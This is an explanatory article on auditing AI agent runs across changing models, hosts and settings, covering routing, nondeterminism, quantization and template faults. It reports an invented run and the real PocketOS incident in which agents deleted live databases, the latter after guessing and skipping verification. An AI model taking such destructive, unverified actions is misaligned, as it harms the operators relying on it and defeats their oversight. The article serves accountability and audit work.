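# Auditing AI agent runs when the model, the provider or the settings change between calls

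## Agent runs, model calls and what an auditor has to establish

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by sending a series of requests to a language model and acting on the responses. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or make payments, whereas a chatbot only returns text. One task can take dozens of requests, which may not all go to the same model or the same company's servers. A substitute model may handle a request when the preferred one is overloaded, and the preferred model's settings may change from one request to the next.

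Auditing an agent run means working out afterwards what the agent did and what produced each step. This is primarily the job of the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. After a serious failure, an outside investigator may also have to do it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the goal of being able to determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. An operator may have a good record of an agent's actions but still not know which model answered each request.

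### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does the rest of an agent's work. It builds each request, runs the tools and keeps the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's task. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured text specifying an action such as running a command. The harness carries out the action and sends a new request containing the old one, the tool call and its result. The loop stops when the model responds without a tool call.

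A model call is one request and its response. An agent run is all the model calls and tool actions for one task. Anthropic's documentation describes a run of four calls in which a user wants failing tests fixed. In the first call, the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. In the second, it requests the contents of two files. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, which passes. The fourth returns a sentence reporting success.

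Codex sends the history with each call instead of relying on the server to store it. Later calls therefore include whatever earlier calls produced, even text from a different model, and a mistake in the third call becomes ordinary input to the sixth. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction, which can lose material. In Codex the shortened history includes an encrypted item. The model's reasoning is also passed between calls in encrypted form, alongside a readable summary. Even an operator who saved every byte would be unable to read some of the material that shaped later calls.

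An agent can also start a subagent, another agent that does part of the task with its own model calls. In Anthropic's harness, only the subagent's final response goes back to the main agent. The usage figure at the end of a run covers only the main loop, so an auditor who relies on it will miss the subagents' usage. A separate field gives the total for the main agent and all subagents.

Some harnesses make model calls easier to count. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, states that each pass through the loop is exactly one model call, marked by a start and an end event in the log. GitHub also promises that there are no hidden calls, but this promise cannot cover what happens to a request after it leaves the harness.

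### The path of one call

First, a request can fail and be sent again. Harnesses usually send requests through the model vendor's software library, which retries failed requests automatically. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives a default of two retries after a dropped connection, a rate limit or a server fault. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* gives up to four in Python. These retries happen on the operator's side, where the operator can see them and switch them off, but code higher up in the harness may record one call when three requests were sent.

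The request may then pass through a router, a service that decides which provider receives it. A provider is the organisation whose servers run the model for that call. Many models are available from several providers at different prices, and OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes how one large router chooses among them. The router sets aside providers with recent outages, then picks at random from the rest, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. A provider charging $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) is therefore nine times as likely to be picked first as one charging $3. The operator can restrict the choice to named providers or forbid backups, which is one form of pinning. The operator can also list fallback models. By default, any error, including an outage, an over-long prompt or a content filter flag, then sends the request to the next model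 on the list.

Routers can do more than choose a model. According to OpenRouter's *Router Metadata*, the service may compress the history before passing it on, run filters, and repair malformed output before returning it. The response includes the name of the model that finally answered, but it includes these other steps only if the operator requests an extra field, which OpenRouter labels experimental and omits from responses served from its cache. The router's owner controls this stage and sees the traffic in both directions, while the operator sees only what the owner discloses.

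The provider turns the request into the prompt that the model receives. Bolin notes that OpenAI's server fixes the order of the opening items and supplies the content of the system message, which holds the highest-priority instructions. A perfect copy of the harness's request therefore does not show exactly what the model received. The provider also controls the hardware, the software and the numerical precision used, and neither the operator nor the router can inspect any of this. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, sees all of it if it is also the provider. It sees nothing of the call if another company is hosting the model from published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

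### Requested model, served model, serving configuration

An auditor has to distinguish three facts about each call. The requested model is the one named in the request, and the served model is the one that produced the response. The serving configuration is everything other than the model's weights that affects the response: numerical precision, software, prompt template, hidden instructions, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

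The model and provider names in a record can mislead an auditor. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has one field for the requested model and another for the model that generated the response. Its sample values are the general name "gpt-4" for the request and the dated version "gpt-4-0613" for the response, so the two fields can differ even when no model was substituted. Under the same conventions, the provider field is based on the best information available to the recording software and may not name the actual provider.

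The requested model is easy to establish because the operator's harness wrote the request. The operator normally relies on the provider or the router to report which model was served. The serving configuration is the hardest to establish because the provider doesn't disclose much of it. OpenAI at one time returned a "system fingerprint" with its responses, a code representing its server configuration. Customers could see from a changed code that something in the configuration had changed, but not what.

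The auditability gap is the difference between these facts and what the surviving records prove. Here, records prove a fact about a call only if that fact is the same in every history that fits the records. A log can contain many entries and still fail that test. *LEDGER (2026)*, a system for tracing agent sessions, starts from the same observation that being able to see events is not enough to make them auditable.

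Nian and colleagues formalize this for rules that a machine can check. Checking such a rule has three possible outcomes: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the outcome is always the third, however many events the log holds. For example, an operator might allow only one approved model to take part in runs that can delete data. Without a field for the served model, nobody can check any run against that rule.

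An auditor may be unable to reconstruct a timeline even when no fields are missing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank reviewing bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The bank needs to know which model version was live at the time, and with which prompt templates and settings. According to the paper, in many current deployments these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

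### An invented run

In an invented example, a company asks its agent to free disk space by deleting an unused copy of its customer database. The harness requests Model A every time, through a router. Providers P and Q both host Model A, and the operator has listed Model B, at provider R, as a fallback.

| Call | Made by | Served by | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main agent | Model A at P | Tool call to list the databases; the result shows clients_1 and clients_2 |
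| 2 | Main agent | Model A at P | Tool call to start a subagent, with the website's configuration file in its prompt |
| 3 | Subagent | Model A at P | Final answer: the website uses clients_1 |
| 4 | Main agent | Model A at Q, after an attempt at P timed out | Tool call to compare the sizes of the two databases |
| 5 | Main agent | Model B at R, after Q rejected the request over a rate limit | A note that clients_1 is the unused copy, and a tool call to close its open connections |
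| 6 | Main agent | Model A at Q | Tool call to delete clients_1 |

The harness carries out the last tool call, and the company's live customer database is gone.

The run has six calls but eight attempts, since calls 4 and 5 each needed two. The caller may have no identifier to quote to the provider for the attempt that timed out. Anthropic sends its request identifiers with the response, and according to its documentation, a network can drop an idle connection before any response arrives.

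The error and the deletion also came from different models. Model B wrote a note that contradicted the subagent's finding, and Model A then acted on the note and issued the deletion. An investigator who knew only that the harness had requested Model A throughout would have no reason to suspect a second model. If each of the six calls could have gone to either A or B, that record is consistent with 2⁶ = 64 different assignments of models to calls. A trustworthy served-model entry for each of the main agent's five calls would reduce the number to two, because only the model that served the subagent's call would still be unknown.

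An investigator arriving the next morning would want to know at least the following:

- How many calls and attempts did the run contain, including any outside the main agent's history?
- Which model and which provider answered each one?
- Did provider P finish a response to the timed-out attempt, and did any software act on it?
- What sent call 5 to Model B, and who had set that rule?
- What text did Model B receive? Had the harness or the router shortened the history, so that the subagent's finding dropped out?
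- Did P and Q run Model A under the same serving configuration?
- Would Model A have picked the right database at call 5?
- Did the company's own rules allow Model B to take part in a task with deletion rights?

### Reproducing, reconstructing and explaining

Reproducing an output means sending the same input again and getting the same response. Reconstructing a run means establishing which calls took place, in what order, and what answered each one. Explaining an action means finding out why the agent took it. An auditor who can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

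Suppose the investigator sends the input of call 6 to Model A and gets the same deletion command. Reproducing the output doesn't show which model wrote the note in call 5. It also doesn't confirm that Model A answered call 6, because Model B might well return the same command to a prompt that already names clients_1 as the unused copy.

An auditor may be able to reconstruct a run from its records without being able to reproduce it. Even if the records of all eight attempts are complete, rerunning call 5 could produce the correct database name, because text generation is partly random. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that incident reports state the exact model version, the temperature and the random seeds so that investigators can rerun the incident. Those details help, but OpenAI's guidance on its seed setting warned that outputs could differ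 even when the seed, the parameters and the fingerprint all matched.

Explanation is harder to define, and sometimes requires less information. The note in call 5 explains the deletion in call 6, whichever model wrote the note, and the company could learn from that alone to require human approval for deletions. A full list of calls would not explain why Model B swapped the two names. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from what evidence supported it. Model B's note influenced the deletion, although the subagent's answer was evidence against it.

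An incident from April 2026 shows how easily people can state a cause without enough evidence. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database and backups to a single command from a coding agent. Its founder identified the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the model later "confessed" that it had guessed and skipped verification.

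That confession may be accurate, but it came from another model call after the event, and its text depended on the prompt and on which model answered. An account written afterwards deserves less trust than reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Ezell and colleagues urge caution even about that earlier reasoning, because it does not always match the process behind the action.

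## Why the same request can produce different answers

An auditor who resends a recorded request may get a different response even if the model, provider and settings are unchanged. Some of the variation is deliberate because the software picks each token at random. The rest comes from rounding errors and remains even when random selection is turned off.

### How a token is drawn

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The conversion uses the softmax function. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

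pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the logits and so concentrates the probability on the leading token. Suppose an agent has come across an unfamiliar database and only three words can come next:

| Next word | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% | 73.1% |
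| ask | 1 | 24.5% | 0.67% | 26.9% |
| delete | 0 | 9.0% | 0.0045% | 0% |

The agent writes "delete" about once in 11 attempts at temperature 1 and about once in 22,000 at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit instead, which is called greedy decoding.

The last column shows the effect of top-p, a setting that keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. "Check" and "ask" together have 91% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.9 rules out "delete", and the software rescales the other two so their probabilities add up to 100%.

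The random draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A fixed seed therefore fixes the numbers but not the probabilities. In the example, a number below 0.66524 gives "check" and one slightly above it gives "ask", so 0.6652 gives "check". If a rounding error lowers the probability of "check" to 0.6651, the same number gives "ask".

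Customers of hosted models have limited control over any of this. Microsoft warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and system fingerprint match. A customer on OpenAI's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). OpenRouter says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or top-p, and that the router ignores them. A logged temperature of 0 therefore shows the setting the harness sent, which may have had no effect.

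### Rounding and the other requests in the batch

Greedy decoding often returns different text for the same request, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions.

Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a total that rounds down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next. The two totals differ by almost 0.8%. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

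The order of addition changes because a server handles requests from many customers together, in batches of varying size. Computing one logit requires long sums, which the software divides among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU). When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the software may split each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then add up the partial results. The number of other requests on the server can therefore change a request's logits, even though no text passes between requests.

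Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the way the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) quotes their account and argues that it misses the main cause. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. According to the company, outputs vary because the server's load changes, and a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. If that is right, exact reproduction could require the requests that other customers sent at the same moment, which the operator never sees.

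Answers can also vary without load from other requests. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on an Nvidia H100 with a single prompt in the batch and got more than one text from four greedy runs. The texts became identical only after they switched off the default routine for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. They traced one divergence to a logit that changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens.

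Caching also matters, particularly for agents, because each call in a run repeats most of the previous one and a provider can save work by keeping the intermediate results. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that processing 100 tokens together and then 50 one by one groups the additions differently from processing all 150 together. The server may reuse cached results from the previous call during a run, but it will probably compute everything afresh if an investigator sends the same text a week later, and that alone could change the answer. The number of GPUs that share the model also has an effect, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

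These errors are tiny and usually change nothing, because the most likely token is far ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two answers to the same question that are identical until they reach such a near-tie, where "know" leads "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer and "have" leads "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. Greedy decoding then picks different words, and because every later token depends on the text so far, the answers may never match again.

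Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

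### How much the answers vary

Differences in wording are often harmless, so an auditor also needs to know how often the substance of an answer changes. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models through hosted interfaces in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on the same questions varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

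Individual answers vary even more than the totals, because a question that flips from right to wrong can cancel out another that flips the other way. On college mathematics, Mixtral got 75% of the questions right in at least one of the ten runs but only 3% right in all ten. Stability also varied greatly with the task. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions in a logic task, but for only 50% of the college mathematics questions. For none of the mathematics questions did it produce the same text in all ten runs. Longer answers were generally less stable.

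These models are now old. The study could not establish why their answers varied, because the researchers could not see the servers, and a provider might have changed its hardware or software between runs. When the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, it gave identical results. This suggests that the serving software, rather than the model, caused the variation.

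Yuan and colleagues controlled the servers and could vary one thing at a time. They ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation across the configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer changes accuracy by more than three percentage points, which exaggerates the swings. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's deviation was about one point, but more than 90% of the answers still diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models are especially prone to divergence because they write very long answers and often reach near-ties between possible next tokens.

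Newer measurements isolate the effect of load. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. Qi and colleagues found that two of 188 requests that called for a function call produced a different call when only the other requests in the batch changed, which for an agent can mean a different action.

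### Deterministic inference and its cost

Software can remove this variation by always adding numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 of its Feynman texts came out identical. The two leading open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added this approach as an option that is off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the models on which it has passed tests. The SGLang documentation also guarantees that, at temperatures above 0, repeating a request with the same seed gives the same response. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang derives the random noise from the seed because the standard sampling function can give different draws when the batch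 changes.

Determinism slows inference because a server that must add numbers in a fixed order can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a job that took 26 seconds in standard vLLM took 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse problem for shared servers, where a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%.

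More recent tests on larger models showed a greater slowdown. Xin and colleagues served two models on four GPUs each. SGLang's deterministic mode took between 1.59 and 6.34 times as long per output token as the standard mode, depending on the load, and vLLM's took between 2.83 and 10.3 times as long. Their system, Detent, fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Qi and colleagues protect individual requests by fixing the dimensions of the batch, and measured less than 1% extra latency over ordinary batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. *CoRun* (2026) also fixes the dimensions and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant methods. Determinism may therefore soon add little overhead, but these are research systems.

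The existing modes also have gaps. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference deterministic only if the same prompt and random generator state always give the same logits, down to the last bit, when the model and deployment are fixed. They varied the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and the use of the cache. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, while SGLang's passed with one attention routine but failed with another. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. These failures are less serious than they sound, because a mismatch in the last bit usually doesn't change the token, but a mode that works for one model may not work for another.

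All of this helps only those who run the server. An operator who buys calls from a provider can't switch on deterministic mode.

### From one call to a whole run

A small chance of a different answer matters more when an agent makes hundreds of calls. Suppose each call independently has a 1% chance of a consequential divergence, meaning a difference that changes what the agent goes on to do. The chance that a rerun gets through 200 calls without one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one divergence is

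1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

For a run of six calls it is about 6%, and it passes 50% at 69 calls.

The 1% figure is close to the rate Qi and colleagues found, two changed function calls in 188, but so few cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 3.8%. Over 200 calls, that range would put the chance of at least one changed function call between 45% and more than 99%. Not every changed function call would matter.

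Calls also probably don't diverge independently of one another. Near-ties cluster in hard or vague tasks. If one task in ten had a 10% risk of diverging at every call and the others had none, the average risk per call would still be 1%, but only about 10% of 200-call runs would diverge. Calls in the same run also tend to share a server, a period of heavy or light load and a cached history, so their rounding errors may be related. A difference in one call also affects the next. An agent that tries the wrong file may get an error message and correct itself, or it may build on the mistake.

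*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office-type tasks, ten times each, at temperature 1, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the arguments they passed had a similarity of only 0.69. Differences in the choice of tools were significantly linked with failure, but differences in the arguments, such as the phrasing of a search, were not. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps in 60% of cases. Vague tasks produced much less consistent arguments than clear ones.

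Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. They repeated each combination ten times, and the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst repetition. Temperature 0 did not reliably narrow this range, but it delayed the point at which the runs diverged. For one model, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

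A difference of one token can change whether an agent solves a task. At temperature 0, an agent working on the Django web framework began two runs with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, it planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run, it looked in one file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

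An operator might still want temperature 0 for a tidier record, but it can reduce the number of tasks a model solves. In the same experiments, one model solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, with the harness unchanged.

Newer models also vary between runs, in their conclusions as well as their wording. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse identical simulated financial data several times and give a yes-or-no answer on whether it supported a claim. Two runs disagreed in 12% of cases for the model listed as Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

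### What a different answer proves

A different output on a second attempt does not show that the model was changed. In the Feynman experiment, no text appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two responses picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time, even with the same model behind both. Replacing the model could raise that rate to 100% at most. Seeing two different texts should therefore raise an investigator's odds that someone replaced the model by no more than about 8%, for example from one in ten to roughly one in nine.

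Comparing the quality of the work is not a much better way to detect a change of model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination of agent and model 52 times. Switching to a larger model from the same family clearly improved the average result, but by less than the typical spread between identical runs. In comparisons of one run from each model, the smaller one did better 28% of the time. An operator therefore can't conclude from one afternoon of poor results that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. The researchers could not rule out changes on the provider's side in their own runs, because the service did not record which build of the model answered.

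An investigator can learn more by sending the recorded request many times and seeing how the responses vary. If the logged response is one of several that the model regularly gives, a different answer on a repeat run needs no further explanation. If the logged response never appears in hundreds of attempts, and those attempts mostly agree with one another, a change in the model, the settings or the input becomes more plausible. For long texts, the investigator has to compare the actions or conclusions, since the exact wording may never recur.

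An operator who hosts an open-weight model in a deterministic mode can learn far more from a single mismatch. Suppose the investigator restores the recorded software, hardware, settings and seed, and sends the logged request under several different loads. If the model returns the same text every time, but that text differs from the log, random draws and batch effects are unlikely explanations. Either the weights or some part of the configuration differed at the time of the incident, or the model received a different request from the one in the log.

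## Why the same model behaves differently on different hosts

Any company with enough GPUs can host an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and sell access to it. Each host chooses its own serving configuration. Random sampling and rounding errors make a model's answers vary from run to run without changing its overall behavior, but a host's choices can change that behavior, including how often an agent uses its tools and how often it gets a task right.

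The serving software alone can change a model's results substantially. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with the same weights, the same GPU, 16-bit precision, greedy decoding and one prompt at a time. They changed only the serving program, comparing five popular ones with a standard reference library. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and test, the best and worst programs were less than six percentage points apart. The largest gap was 16.6 points, on school mathematics, where a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% with the reference library and 61.9% with Ollama, a program for running models locally. The two gave different answers to 27% of the questions. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 points between programs.

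### Quantization

Quantization means storing a model's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and lets a host serve more customers per GPU. Suppose a model multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the results to get the logit for one token. A simple 4-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, multiplied by a shared step size. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.1. An 8-bit scheme uses whole numbers from −127 to 127, so its step is about 0.0055.

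| Input | Original weight | 8-bit weight | 4-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.331 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 |
| **Logit** | **0.73** | **0.728** | **0.6** |

If a competing token has a logit of 0.65, the 8-bit version still ranks the original token higher, but the 4-bit version ranks the competing token higher. In a real model, the errors in thousands of weights partly cancel, and the common formats fp8 and fp4 space their values better than this example does. But the error in a stored weight is the same on every call, so repeating the request won't average it out.

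Heavy quantization may therefore make an agent choose wrongly each time it reaches a particular point where two options score almost equally. Long reasoning contains more of these points, so it gives the agent more chances to go wrong. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, explains that it tests hosts of its models with a mathematics competition because long answers expose quantization damage that short tests miss.

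Heavy compression can make a model much less accurate. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics competition on 11 hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while CompactifAI, which advertises highly compressed models, scored 36.7% (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

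A low-precision label is poor evidence that a host has made a model worse. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a 4-bit format, so a host serving them in 4 bits is using the original precision. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists 8-bit weights as the recommended form of GLM-5.2. Even a host that goes below the developer's precision may do well. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, a post for OpenRouter, says that DeepInfra was the only host serving DeepSeek 3.1 in fp4 and that its benchmark results were quite competitive.

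Some hosts may also serve versions of 8 bits or fewer without explicitly disclosing it. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the operators of the French government's public website for comparing models, reports this problem, notably for hosts reached through OpenRouter.

### Prompt templates

A small program called the chat template turns a list of messages into the single text that a language model receives. Special markers in this text show where each message starts and who wrote it. Developers train each model on one exact layout, so a host that gets the layout slightly wrong gives the model unfamiliar input.

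vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of a bad case. He ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it about 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own service had returned almost 1,300 valid tool calls on this test. The vLLM server returned 218.

The largest fault was that the prompt lacked the final marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the settings a template explicitly declares. Kimi's template had not declared the setting that adds this marker, so vLLM dropped the setting without an error message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering it.

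A second fault particularly affected agents, whose histories often contain a tool call with no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, but the template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's brackets and quotation marks into the prompt.

Hosts can also alter a prompt that the caller has already formatted. Pape and colleagues applied the template themselves and told Ollama to leave the text unchanged, but it still added a start-of-sequence marker. When they removed the marker, Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics rose by 8.34 points. A copy of the harness's request would not contain that marker.

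### Tool-call parsers

The model writes its tool calls as text, and a parser on the server must recognise each call and convert it into the structured form that the harness can execute. If the parser misses a call, the harness may receive ordinary text, or nothing. An agent loop normally ends when a response contains no tool call, so the run can stop halfway with a statement of what the agent was about to do.

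In the Kimi case, the parser required every call to have an identifier such as "functions.search:2". When the history included calls from another system with identifiers like "search:0", the model sometimes copied that format, and the parser discarded an otherwise valid call. One host's output can therefore cause a failure on the next host. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model receives them.

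After the template repairs, the vLLM server returned 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones, some of them to tools not included in the current request. Moonshot's service also has a component that prevents the model from producing such calls. People who know Kimi K2 through the official service are therefore judging the weights together with software that other hosts may lack.

A log can also record a failure as the model's when the model never received the request. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool request to four serving programs. Ollama refused it for two model families, Phi-3 and Gemma-3, because a fixed flag in their templates marked them as not supporting tools. llama.cpp ran the same weights and returned a response. In its default setup, vLLM refused the request for both models tested on it, while SGLang accepted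 the request but returned the call as text.

The harness in this study retried the refused requests, stopped, and saved a generic error message as if the assistant had written it. An analyst counting tool calls would have scored Phi-3 and Gemma-3 at 0%, although neither model had run. Tang and Zheng tested small, mostly old models, and their finding about logging concerns one harness; other harnesses keep proper error records. But an investigator who reads "the agent took no action" should check that the request reached a model.

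Forcing the model to produce valid calls can cause a different failure, in which it cannot end the task. When Tang and Zheng restricted the output to well-formed calls to existing tools, all nine local models produced a valid call every time. The weaker models then had no way to finish, and one took 869 turns in a single task before the researchers stopped it.

Extra software between the harness and the server adds more places for information to go missing. Red Hat (2026), in *How to prevent AI inference stack silent failures*, tested gpt-oss-120b on tool-calling tasks with several turns, using old and new versions of vLLM and of an interface layer called OGX:

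| | Old vLLM | New vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| **Old OGX** | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| **New OGX** | 43.6% | 51.4% |

The one-point changes could be due to chance. The gain of more than six points appeared only when Red Hat updated both parts. An operator who recorded only one version number therefore could not tell which of two quite different systems had served a run.

### Context and output limits

Hosts set their own limits on how much text a model may read and write. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of Chinese open-weight models in late 2025 and found that context limits varied for the same model. The paper treats the limit as a threshold, since a host whose limit is too low for a task can't do the task at all, while a slightly slower host is only slightly worse.

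An agent is more likely than a chatbot to exceed a host's input limit because its history grows with each call. A run may work for 40 calls and fail on the 41st. If the host returns an error, the harness can shorten the history or switch hosts, but if the host silently cuts the input, the agent may continue without its early instructions.

Hosts can also limit the length of a model's output. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer or tool call, so a tight limit cuts off the answer or tool call and leaves only the reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut responses off before the model had finished reasoning. On a set of hard academic questions, the most restrictive scored no more than half as much as a properly configured copy.

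The harness may not detect a host's failure. Li and colleagues, who work for a company that runs a routing service, found that some hosts returned a success code with a response that was empty or contained an error message. A harness that checks only the code could treat an empty response as the agent's final answer.

Operators can prevent some of this by specifying a maximum output length, because OpenRouter then sends the request only to hosts that support a response that long.

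### Settings that have no effect

A host can accept a setting and ignore it. In the August 2025 test of gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis requested high reasoning effort, but Azure ran every request at medium because its old version of vLLM didn't apply the setting. Azure scored 80% as a result, and 93.3% after Microsoft updated the software. A customer who requested high effort during the fault would have logged "high" for every call.

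Routers can cause the same problem. By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a host that doesn't support all of the request's settings. Such a host receives only the settings it supports, according to the documentation of *openrouter-rs 0.5.0*, a software library for the service. Operators can turn on an option that requires the host to support every setting.

Settings the operator leaves out can matter just as much, because the host fills them in. Ollama's default repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. When Pape and colleagues turned it off, the small DeepSeek model gained 11.67 points on school mathematics. The penalty seems particularly unsuitable for agents, which must constantly repeat file names and identifiers exactly.

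Users reported odd benchmark scores for one of Moonshot's models, and Moonshot traced a significant share of them to misused sampling parameters. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when that model is reasoning.

Faults like these account for the largest gaps that Pape and colleagues measured. An operator who controls the server can fix the faults, but smaller differences remain. Changing a single speed optimisation moved some scores on a 198-question science test by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions, in either direction.

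### Measuring tool calls across hosts

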